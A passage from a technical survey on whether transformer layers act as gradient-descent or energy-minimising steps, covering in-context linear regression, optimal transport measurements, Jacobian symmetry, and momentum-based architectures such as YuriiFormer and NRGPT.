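In this example, the turns shrink only because earlier updates have accumulated. Nothing is approaching a minimum, although the shrinking turns might look like an optimiser slowing down near one.

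The state's growth still affects the loss. The readout normalises the state, so doubling the state's length halves the early-exit gradient. An update with the same length and cosine then lowers the loss only half as much to first order. Growth of the state therefore acts like a falling learning rate, although no block has to compute how much error remains.

*Attention Residuals* reports that later layers learn to compensate by producing longer updates. This may help explain why Aubry and colleagues found exponential growth. If updates grow at the same rate as the state, their size relative to the state stays constant. A study that reports only the length of the updates, or only the angles between states, can therefore mislead readers about whether the steps are getting smaller.

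The Kimi Team's alternative lets each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers differently instead of adding them equally. In such a network, the formula $h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$ does not hold, so the Taylor argument doesn't apply in its original form.

### Whether layers move states as cheaply as possible

Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, tested for a property that small gradient steps would have. A layer moves a cloud of token states to new positions. Optimal transport pairs the old positions with the new ones to minimize the total squared distance between them. If two states at 0 and 1 on a line move to 10 and 11, the optimal pairing matches 0 with 10 and 1 with 11.

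The connection with descent comes from a theorem by Brenier, which says that the cheapest map is the gradient of a convex function $\varphi$. A layer that follows this map has the update

$$F(h) = \nabla\varphi(h) - h = -\nabla\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2 - \varphi(h)\big),$$

so it performs exact steepest descent on the function in brackets. Conversely, a short enough gradient step on any smooth function is an optimal transport map. But the function need not have anything to do with the loss. Adding the same vector to every state is also optimal transport, whatever it does to the predictions.

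Quemy compared the moves in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m with the cheapest ones, using samples of 4,000 states and a projection to 16 dimensions. Most of the analysis used one state per vocabulary token, averaged over all its occurrences. After removing the movement that all states shared, the rank correlations between actual and optimal moves in Pythia-160m were:

| Layer | Averaged states | Individual occurrences |
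|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 2–10 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.26–0.56 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 (last) | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The last layer of Pythia-410m also reached 0.88 on averaged states. In Pythia-160m, training raised the agreement at the last layer from 0.64 to 0.86 on a common set of documents, but lowered it at the first layer from 0.52 to 0.37. The last layer's agreement is fairly high before training because the layer is almost linear then, and Quemy notes that such a map agrees with optimal transport anyway.

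The costs are less informative about individual layers. In Pythia-160m, the moves were large enough to judge at only four of the twelve layers. Three of these had optimal costs to within the method's precision of 10–15%, and the last layer's cost was 14–27% above the optimum. Combining several middle layers into one move gave costs close to the optimum. The comparison uses only the states at the start and end, so a low overall cost doesn't show that the layers take a direct route between them.

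The last layer is therefore the best candidate for steepest descent on some function of the state. We don't know whether that function resembles the expected loss, because Quemy compared the moves with optimal transport, not a loss gradient.

The shared movement that Quemy removed also matters for the earlier Pythia cosines. It made up about 99% of the squared movement of the averaged states at the last layer of Pythia-160m, and well over half at most other layers. Averaging over contexts inflates these shares, but they still show that updates can contain large constant offsets, so a shuffled baseline would be useful for the cosines.

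### The part of an update that depends on one token

A constant offset is the simplest example of an update that doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) asked how much of each update he could predict from the token's own state in seven small language models, including two Mamba models. For each state, he found 64 similar states, fitted a simple map from their values before the layer to their values after it, and used the map to predict the update.

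The predicted updates pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones. The difference between the real and predicted states pointed mostly in other directions. Yoo then replaced the layer's output with the prediction and ran the rest of the model. Larger prediction errors tended to accompany larger changes in the model's output, with average rank correlations from 0.32 in DistilGPT2 to 0.91 in Pythia-70M.

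Yoo concludes that the remainder contains a disproportionate share of the functionally important computation. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because larger changes to a hidden state usually change the output more, whatever their direction. A comparison with random changes of the same size would be a better test. The remainder also depends on the kind of map fitted. Where the simple maps fitted worst, their errors had almost no correlation with the change in output (0.06), while the errors of small neural networks had a correlation of 0.53.

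A mostly per-token update is compatible with descent, since the early-exit gradient at a token also depends only on that token's state and the correct next token. But a block that only re-encodes the state would also give a per-token update, without necessarily improving the prediction. New information from the context has to come through attention, or through the recurrent memory in Mamba, and a map from one token's state can capture it only indirectly. The part of the update that lowers the loss could therefore lie mostly in the small remainder that this map doesn't predict. Measuring the update-gradient cosine separately for the predicted part and the remainder would test this.

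## Transformers trained on regression examples in the prompt

A residual block doesn't have access to the correct answer, so researchers have put solved examples in the prompt. The network can then compute its error on those examples, and researchers can compare each layer's update with an explicit gradient step.

The usual task is linear regression. Each prompt lists several pairs of $x$ and $y$ from a new random linear function $y = w\cdot x$, followed by a query $x$ whose $y$ the network must predict. Memorising one function doesn't help, because the next prompt uses another. The network has to work out the function from the prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

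### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights with which a single linear attention layer takes one gradient step. Each token holds a pair, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, and the query token has a zero in place of its label. The layer updates every token by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)\,\big[(W_K e_i)\cdot(W_Q e_j)\big],$$

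where the sum runs over the $N$ examples. In the simplest version, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ pick out the input $x$, $W_V$ picks out the label with its sign reversed, and $P$ multiplies by $\eta/N$. The inputs stay the same, and each label entry becomes

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

Now take half the mean squared error on the examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

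One gradient step of size $\eta$ from $w = 0$ gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The layer subtracts exactly the prediction of this new $w$ at $x_j$. After the layer, each example's label entry holds the remaining error, and the query's entry holds the negative of the prediction.

For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query at $x = 3$ and a step size of 0.1, $\eta/N$ is 0.05 and the layer subtracts 0.05 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 1.5 from the query's entry. A second layer with the same weights performs the next gradient descent step, because the label entries now hold the errors that remain after the first.

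| | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example's label entry | 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Second example's label entry | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Weight $w$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Loss on the examples | 5 | 2.81 | 1.58 |
| Prediction at $x = 3$ | 0 | 1.5 | 2.63 |

The network never stores $w$. It is implicit in the errors, and more layers would bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

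### Trained layers compared with gradient steps

To see whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer to minimize the squared error on the query. Each training prompt was new and had ten pairs with ten-dimensional inputs. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero, using a step size they had tuned on 10,000 prompts.

On 10,000 further prompts, they measured the distance between the two sets of predictions and compared how each prediction changes with the query's input. The layer's prediction is linear in that input, so this sensitivity is the weight vector it estimates from the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was close to 1, and both methods had a loss of about 0.2.

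Ten noiseless examples normally determine the function exactly, but for inputs drawn as in this experiment, the best single gradient step removes only about half of the expected squared error. Two methods that both solve a task perfectly will always agree, so agreement between methods that leave this much error is more informative.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on this kind of task, which explains the agreement. The trained layer's behaviour therefore shows that training found the optimum, but it is weak evidence about what a larger network would learn.

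Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights, which are better evidence about the internal algorithm than matching predictions are. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices closely resembled the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. The trained layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, because the tuned step size was too large for them.

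They then applied the trained layer repeatedly. With full-size updates, both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged. When they scaled each update by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 repetitions, and the layer's loss curve matched that of gradient descent. Repeating the last block of ResNet-110 likewise helped only with shorter steps. The 0.75 result is for a single repeated layer, though, and the successive layers of a deep network may not behave the same way.

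### Deeper networks and corrected curvature

Networks trained with two or more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each layer:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top.$$

The matrix $S$ sets the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the curvature is very uneven, because a step small enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. The change of inputs turns a curvature $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to about 1.5.

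A network that applied one trained layer twice matched GD++ in its weights as well as its predictions and sensitivities. A network with five separate layers matched GD++ only in its predictions and sensitivities, and the match required tuning a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the five-layer network's trained weights with the constructed weights raised the loss.

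The match also weakened as the networks became more like ordinary transformers. A layer with one softmax attention head couldn't reproduce a gradient step, although a layer with two came much closer. Normalisation before the attention layer reduced accuracy and agreement with gradient descent.

When $x$ and $y$ were separate tokens, as they would be in text, a two-layer network matched one gradient step. Its first layer apparently copied each label next to its input, and only the second performed the gradient step, so the number of layers needn't equal the number of steps.

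Two papers on fitting a line through points in the prompt show why a network that matches gradient descent's error may not be taking the same steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a three-layer linear attention network whose output approximates two gradient steps. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trains a smaller network and finds an average squared error of 0.000058, comparable to the error after four gradient steps of size 0.5. The paper concludes that the network seems too simple to carry out four steps, so it must reach that accuracy another way.

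Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, give a broader account of what such layers learn. Each layer takes a step

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - A_k\nabla L(w_k),$$

in which the matrix $A_k$ rescales the gradient. *Context Collapse* (2026) sets out the conditions on a linear transformer's weights under which its forward pass has this form. This claim has more content than calling Pythia's updates "preconditioned descent", because $A_k$ is part of the layer's trained weights and has to work for every prompt.

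A fixed matrix helps when inputs vary in similar ways from prompt to prompt. If they usually vary ten times as much along one axis as along another, the layer can take shorter steps along the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as rescaling by the inverse of the typical covariance, the matrix of how much inputs vary in each direction. If the axes change at random from prompt to prompt, no fixed rescaling suits every prompt.

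### Convergence like a second-order method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that transformers' predictions improve too quickly with depth for the models to be using gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with ordinary softmax attention on prompts of up to 40 regression examples with 20-dimensional inputs. At each layer, they trained a new linear readout and compared its errors with those of known algorithms after different numbers of steps.

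The closest match was iterative Newton's method, a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as the gradient. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, so that $S = X^\top X$ and the exact solution is $w = S^{-1}X^\top y$. The method improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y.$$

In the earlier example, $S$ is 5, $X^\top y$ is 10 and the solution is 2. Starting from $M_0 = 0.05$, the method gives:

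| Newton iterations | Gradient steps with the same result | Weight | Loss on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.98 | 0.0005 |

Each iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps. In the trained transformer, each layer from the third to the ninth advanced by about three iterations, which multiplies that number by eight. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The predictions changed little in the last few layers because they had already converged on the exact solution.

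Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, with new random axes for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer matched the performance of 21 Newton iterations, as it did with evenly spread inputs. Because the axes kept changing, a fixed rescaling of the gradient can't explain this result.

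These comparisons are strong evidence against plain gradient descent in this model, but they don't identify the algorithm. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, gave a similar match, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations with $k+8$ layers, but their construction runs one iteration per layer, while the trained model advanced by three. As with the tuned lens, the new readout at each layer may decode something other than the estimate that later layers use.

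The dispute with von Oswald and colleagues is also narrower than it looks, since both groups reject plain gradient descent as an account of deep networks. Fu and colleagues point out that $k$ gradient steps involve powers of $S$ up to roughly $k$, while $k$ Newton iterations reach the power $2^{k+1}-1$. But GD++ replaces $S$ with $S(I-\gamma S)^2$ at each layer, which triples the highest power, so it can keep up with Newton's method in this respect. Fu and colleagues also cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which a variant of gradient descent reached second-order rates.

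*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to logistic regression, which predicts classes, and shows that two linear attention layers are enough to perform one Newton iteration of matrix inversion. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not which method training finds.

### The loss on the examples and the loss on the query

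Every method in these comparisons lowers the loss on the examples in the prompt. The query's label corresponds to the next token, and no layer has access to it, so a step that improves the fit to the examples can make the prediction for the query worse.

Suppose the true function is $y = x_1 - x_2$. The prompt has one example, the input (2, 1) with label 1, and the query is (0, 1), whose correct label is −1. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step of size 0.1 on the example gives weights (0.2, 0.1). The loss, half the squared error, falls from 0.5 to 0.125 on the example but rises from 0.5 to 0.605 on the query.

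On average, the step does help with the query, so one can calculate what the Pythia measurement would give for a layer that really computes a gradient. If the readout takes only the query's label entry, the early-exit gradient and the constructed layer's update at that token both lie entirely in that entry, so their cosine for a single prompt is −1 or 1. Across many prompts like those of von Oswald and colleagues, if the updates from the best single step are joined into one vector and the gradients into another, the cosine between the two vectors is about −0.71. The square of this cosine, about 0.5, is the share of the squared error that the step removes.

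Pythia's cosines were far closer to zero. Gradient steps on examples in its context could still make up a small part of each update, but the cosines are not evidence that they do.

Even for the loss on the examples, a gradient step on the weights need not be steepest descent on the hidden state. Suppose two examples have inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), and their label entries have errors of 1 and 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to those entries points along (1, 2), but the layer's update points along (−4, −2), because the first example has a larger input and its entry therefore changes more when the weights change. The cosine between the gradient and the update is −0.8, whereas steepest descent would give −1, even though the layer computes the weight gradient exactly.

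### Pretrained language models

Ordinary text also contains something like solved examples, since every earlier token is the known continuation of the tokens before it. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that language models use these examples to fit a small linear model as they read, building a new objective at each position from the tokens so far. A language model could then use the linear model to predict the next token.

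Results from small models trained on regression don't settle whether pretrained models do this. The Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objected that the 2022 paper makes claims about transformers in general but studies small models trained on toy tasks. Von Oswald agreed, in a comment on another post there (*Paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*), that the paper explains the mechanism only in attention-only models and for the simple problems it covers.

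*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tests the stronger claim that in-context learning in pretrained models is equivalent to gradient descent. Shen et al. gave LLaMA-7B up to eight solved examples from each of four text-classification datasets. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples and tested it without those examples in the prompt. In some versions they updated the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one attention layer.

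In-context learning and fine-tuning differed in accuracy, in which ten tokens they ranked highest, and in how they distributed probability over the tokens they had in common. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on news classification. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

They also changed the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a full batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions depended on the order, and more strongly than the predictions of fine-tuning methods that process examples in sequence. This rules out exact full-batch gradient descent. An approximate version could still depend on order, because each token in these models attends only to earlier ones.

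Shen and colleagues also note that the construction requires key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, far more than LLaMA's have. This objection is weaker, because rotating the whole hidden state, and the weights with it, would fill those matrices with nonzero numbers without changing the computation.

Fine-tuning also doesn't test the construction, which updates a small linear model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the parts of LLaMA where such a model might be. Their results are strong evidence against treating in-context learning as ordinary fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence against some layers taking gradient steps on a hidden regression problem.

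Later work has shown more about what transformers can learn than about what pretrained ones do. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trained one layer to reproduce a normalised gradient step, and the training loss fell close to zero in every setting. Because the training target was the result of the gradient step itself, the experiment shows that a layer can learn the step when trained on it directly, but not whether it would learn the step by predicting text.

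In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained language models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. They compared the language models' predictions with those of several algorithms, including linear predictors fitted to the sequence by gradient descent. No class of algorithm matched the language models in every setting and at every sequence length.

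Even a perfect match would not have shown which procedure the models used, because the same class included linear predictors fitted by ridge regression, which can be solved without gradient steps. Dai and colleagues therefore also changed the models' hidden states to test which information affected the output. Some of the information they could decode from earlier layers had no role in the later computation.

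## Transformers read as minimising an energy over tokens

In the regression experiments, the layers descend a loss that the network can compute from solved examples. Another line of work replaces the loss with an energy, a single number computed from the vectors of all the tokens together, and describes layers as steps that lower it. This energy doesn't depend on the correct next token, so a block has all the information it needs to reduce it. But a lower energy doesn't necessarily mean a better prediction.

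### The energy behind attention

Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026), in *YuriiFormer*, start from a result by Geshkovski and colleagues about simplified attention. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the token vectors, and let

$$S = \sum_{i,j} e^{x_i\cdot x_j}.$$

For vectors of fixed length, the sum is largest when they all point the same way. Each $x_i$ appears once as the first member of a pair and once as the second, so

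$$\nabla_{x_i} S = 2\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j.$$

If the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, an attention layer adds the following vector to token $i$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_j e^{x_i\cdot x_j}.$$

This is the gradient divided by $2Z_i$. Attention therefore climbs $S$, which is the same as descending the energy $-S$.

The softmax divides each token's update by $Z_i$, which changes how far the token moves but not its direction. $Z_i$ differs between tokens, so the combined update isn't exactly parallel to the gradient. But every token still moves uphill on $S$, so a short enough step raises $S$.

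For example, suppose two tokens are at right angles, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each puts 73% of its attention on itself and 27% on the other, so the first moves to (1.73, 0.27) and the second to (0.27, 1.73). After we rescale both to length 1, the angle between them is 72 degrees, and the energy has fallen from −7.4 to −8.1. Repeating the layer would bring the tokens even closer.

The prediction can get worse as the tokens move together. Suppose the readout has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) for words A and B, and the correct next word is A for the first token and B for the second. The movement lowers the probability of each correct word from 0.95 to 0.92 and raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.08.

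### The feed-forward network as a potential

A feed-forward network processes each token separately, so its energy is a sum of per-token terms, called a potential. The network adds $W\sigma(Ax+b)$ to a token $x$, where $A$ and $W$ are matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Let $v$ be a function whose derivative is $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is the rectifier, for instance, $v(z)$ is half the square of the positive part of $z$. Then

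$$\nabla_x \sum_k v\big((Ax+b)_k\big) = A^\top\sigma(Ax+b).$$

The update is a gradient ascent step on this potential if $W = A^\top$ and a descent step if $W = -A^\top$. For any other $W$, Zimin and colleagues call it a gradient step modulated by a learned preconditioner, and they treat the value matrix in attention the same way.

This reading is even looser than calling Pythia's updates preconditioned descent, which required them to have a negative dot product with the gradient. Here $W$ can be any matrix, including one that moves the token in a direction that increases the energy. Zimin and colleagues don't claim that transformers consistently lower or raise one fixed energy, and they call optimisation algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

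### When an update is literally a gradient

An update $F(x)$ is the gradient of some function $\varphi$ only if its Jacobian is symmetric, meaning that $\partial F_i/\partial x_j = \partial F_j/\partial x_i$ for all $i$ and $j$. This is because the Jacobian of $\nabla\varphi$ consists of the second derivatives of $\varphi$, which don't depend on the order of differentiation.

The update $(-y, x)$ fails the condition. Its Jacobian is

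$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a state that follows it continuously goes round in a circle. If the update were the gradient of a function, that function would keep rising along the circle and yet return to its starting value.

For the feed-forward network to meet the condition at every state, each hidden unit must in general write to the state along the direction it reads from. Attention needs a similar match between its matrices. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) derives the condition for one token that attends to a fixed context. It holds, for instance, if the value matrix (combined with the output projection) is a multiple of the transposed query-key matrix.

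Language models use causal attention, in which earlier tokens influence later ones but not the reverse. If attention carries any information between tokens, the Jacobian for all tokens together can't be symmetric, so no single energy over the whole sequence has causal attention as its ordinary gradient.

Theoretical papers usually assume the symmetry. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) lists symmetric weights, a single head and continuous depth as the constraints on earlier energy interpretations, and partly relaxes the first two. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) sets each head's value matrix equal to a symmetric query-key matrix. It notes that general transformers don't satisfy this equality, but proves that the total energy still changes in only one direction if the value matrices depart from it slightly. *Analysis of mean-field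 models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) also assumes symmetry and notes that learned weights need not have it.

### How symmetric trained weights are

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured the symmetry of feed-forward updates in models they trained, with 29 to 405 million parameters, and in released models such as OLMo-1B. They split each update's Jacobian into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The antisymmetric part would be zero if the update were an exact gradient. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the write vectors among hidden units, which kept the same read and write vectors but changed how they were paired.

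Every model they trained was more symmetric than all of its random reassignments. Training therefore makes these updates more like gradients. But an update can be more symmetric than every reassignment and still have a large antisymmetric part, so the comparison doesn't show that the updates are gradients.

The eigenvalues of the symmetric part also suggest descent. A block that descends a bowl-shaped function has a Jacobian with negative eigenvalues, because its update opposes any displacement. In the 405-million-parameter model, negative eigenvalues accounted for over 90% of the symmetric part's squared size from the fifth block to the twenty-first. However, a block that only shrinks or erases what is already in the state would have the same kind of Jacobian. Each block also has its own weights, so even blocks with perfectly symmetric Jacobians could each descend a different function.

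*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) found that the query-key matrices of pretrained models are more symmetric in encoder-only models, which read text in both directions, than in decoder-only models, which predict the next token. This result doesn't cover the value matrix, which must also match for attention to be a gradient.

O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined 9,512 heads in fourteen language models. In every head, the symmetric part of the query-key matrix had as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. O'Desky proves that this balance comes from the way heads are built, and is typical whenever the head's dimension is at most half that of the hidden state. The identity matrix in the derivation above has only positive eigenvalues, so tokens attend most to tokens that resemble them. In a typical head, resemblance raises the attention score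 in some directions and lowers it in others. The positive eigenvalues can be much larger in magnitude than the negative ones, so individual heads may still behave much as in the derivation.

### Adding momentum to the layers

If layers are steps of gradient descent, a better optimisation algorithm might make a better transformer. Zimin and colleagues tested this with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. YuriiFormer keeps a second array, the velocity $V$, alongside the hidden state $X$. Leaving out normalisation, each attention or feed-forward layer computes an output $U$ and then sets

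$$V \leftarrow \beta V + \gamma U, \qquad X \leftarrow X + V,$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned numbers. Following a method by Nesterov, the layer computes $U$ at a point slightly ahead of $X$, in the direction of the velocity.

They compared the best YuriiFormer with nanoGPT, a standard transformer, on web pages (OpenWebText) and simple children's stories (TinyStories):

| Data | Layers | Baseline parameters | Baseline loss | YuriiFormer loss |
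|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 12 | 124 million | 1.106 | 1.078 |
| OpenWebText | 12 | 124 million | 2.990 | 2.920 |
| OpenWebText | 24 | 354 million | 2.758 | 2.702 |

The comparison favours YuriiFormer, which has extra embedding tables to set the initial velocity. These add 38.6 million parameters to the smaller model and 51.5 million to the larger one.

*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, 2026) tests further algorithms in a 12-layer model. Its best design, TMMFormer, adds one more learned number that controls how far the state moves along the velocity. TMMFormer reached a loss of 2.934 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.941 for YuriiFormer and 3.008 for the standard transformer. The momentum models had about 163 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the standard one. Widening the standard model to 163 million parameters closed about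 40% of the gap on TinyStories, so most of the gain on that dataset doesn't come from size.

They also separated momentum from preconditioning. Some versions rescaled each entry by its recent size, and others evened out the update's strength across directions. The losses on OpenWebText were:

| | No preconditioning | Entry by entry | Across directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 3.008 | 3.015 | 3.033 |
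| Momentum | 2.945 | 2.991 | 3.010 |

Momentum helped in every column, whereas both kinds of preconditioning made the model worse.

These gains are weak evidence that ordinary transformers descend an energy. Momentum can also be described more simply, without an energy. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, a layer's output $U$ is added to the state in full, then again at half strength after the next layer, at quarter strength after the layer after that, and so on. This gives later layers a second record of what earlier layers produced, which could help regardless of what the layers compute.

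The optimisation view also gives as much reason to expect gains from preconditioning as from momentum, since both can speed up gradient descent. Gai and colleagues argue that preconditioning by rescaling each entry is largely redundant, because the entries already have similar sizes and the model normalises the update afterwards. They may be right, but then the optimisation view can't be used to predict which optimisers will make good transformers.

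The experiments also don't establish whether the layers move up or down an energy. Gai and colleagues write attention as a step down the same sum $S$ that simplified attention climbs. One of Zimin and colleagues' variants subtracts the layers' outputs instead of adding them, and its loss on TinyStories was 1.080, almost the same as YuriiFormer's. A layer can learn to reverse the sign of its own output, so this result is unsurprising. Testing for descent would require measuring an energy across the layers of a trained model, which neither study did.

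### A language model with an energy for each token

Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, built a language model whose updates do follow the gradient of an energy. To allow for causal attention, they gave each token its own energy. With one attention head and the scaling factors left out, the energy of token $A$ is

$$E_A = -\log\sum_{B<A} e^{g_B\cdot Jg_A} + P(g_A),$$

where $g_A$ is the token's normalised vector, $J$ is a learned matrix and $P$ is the potential for the feed-forward part. Each step changes the token by

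$$x_A \leftarrow x_A - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_A}{\partial g_A}.$$

The matrix $\eta$ sets the size of the step and can change its direction. Because the update comes from an energy, $J$ and $\eta$ together determine the value matrix, and the two halves of the feed-forward network share weights. Every layer has the same weights, since every step uses the same energy.

Even so, a token's energy can rise. It depends on the earlier tokens, which move at the same time:

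$$\Delta E_A \approx \frac{\partial E_A}{\partial x_A}\cdot\Delta x_A + \sum_{B<A}\frac{\partial E_A}{\partial x_B}\cdot\Delta x_B.$$

With a suitable $\eta$, the first term is never positive. The second can have either sign, because each earlier token is updated to lower its own energy, whatever the effect on token $A$'s.

Suppose the first token has energy $(x_1-4)^2$ and the second has energy $(x_2-x_1)^2$. Both start at 0, and each gradient step halves a token's distance to its current target:

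| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First token's energy | Second token's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 0.06 | 1 |

The second token's energy rises at first because its target moves away. It falls only once the first token slows down.

The general argument also takes the tokens in order. The first token has no predecessors, so its energy falls from the start. Normalisation keeps the energy from falling forever, so the first token eventually settles. The second token's energy then falls until it settles too, and so on. When Dehmamy and colleagues ran a model for 30 steps on nested list operations, such as taking the maximum or median of several numbers, every token ended with a lower energy than it started with, though some energies rose along the way. A language model with only six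 or twelve steps may stop before most tokens in a long text have settled, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

On the list operations, NRGPT needed about as many parameters as an ordinary transformer with one repeated block to reach 80% accuracy. On OpenWebText, the best models of similar size had these validation losses:

| Model | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, 12 separate layers | 124 million | 2.93 |
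| Ordinary block, repeated 6 times | 126 million | 3.08 |
| NRGPT, repeated 6 times | 128 million | 3.30 |

Repeating one block accounts for 0.15 of NRGPT's deficit, and the restrictions imposed by the energy account for up to another 0.22. Some of that 0.22 may come from tuning, because NRGPT was more sensitive to its training settings. The result still suggests that ordinary transformers benefit from updates that this kind of energy does not allow.

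### CRATE and its objective

CRATE is an image classifier whose designers derived its layers from an explicit objective. As *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) writes it, each layer should lower

$$R^c(Z;U) + \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 - R(Z),$$

where $Z$ contains all the token vectors. The first term is small when the tokens lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces, which $U$ describes. The second counts nonzero entries, and the third rewards tokens for spreading out as a whole. An attention-like step is meant to lower the first term, and a second step makes the vectors sparser.

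*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) measured the first two terms at every layer of a CRATE trained on ImageNet. Both fell at almost every layer. The main exception was the last layer, where the number of nonzero entries rose, which the paper attributes to the linear classifier that follows. The paper did not measure the third term, and it measured each of the other two just after the step designed to lower it.

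*An In-depth Investigation* measured the whole objective in small versions of CRATE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Before training, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. As the models were trained to classify images, it increased at nearly every layer, even though the layers were designed to lower it. The subspaces $U$ differ between layers and change during training, so these measurements don't all evaluate the same function.

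CRATE is also less accurate than ordinary vision transformers. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a CRATE with 77.6 million parameters classified 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly, while a standard vision transformer with 5.7 million reached 71.5%.

### Energy that rises near the output

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why training might raise the energy in the last layers. It treats the tokens as a continuous distribution of points on a sphere and depth as continuous time. Attention uses the same fixed symmetric matrix, with positive eigenvalues, at every depth, and pulls the tokens into a cluster. Only the feed-forward networks learn, with a penalty on large weights. The energy resembles $-S$, with an added term for random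 noise, and is lowest when the tokens form a tight cluster.

The best trained network then goes through up to three phases. Attention first gathers the tokens into a cluster, which lowers the energy. The tokens stay clustered through most of the depth. Near the output, the feed-forward networks can push them out of the cluster, which raises the energy but lowers the prediction loss.

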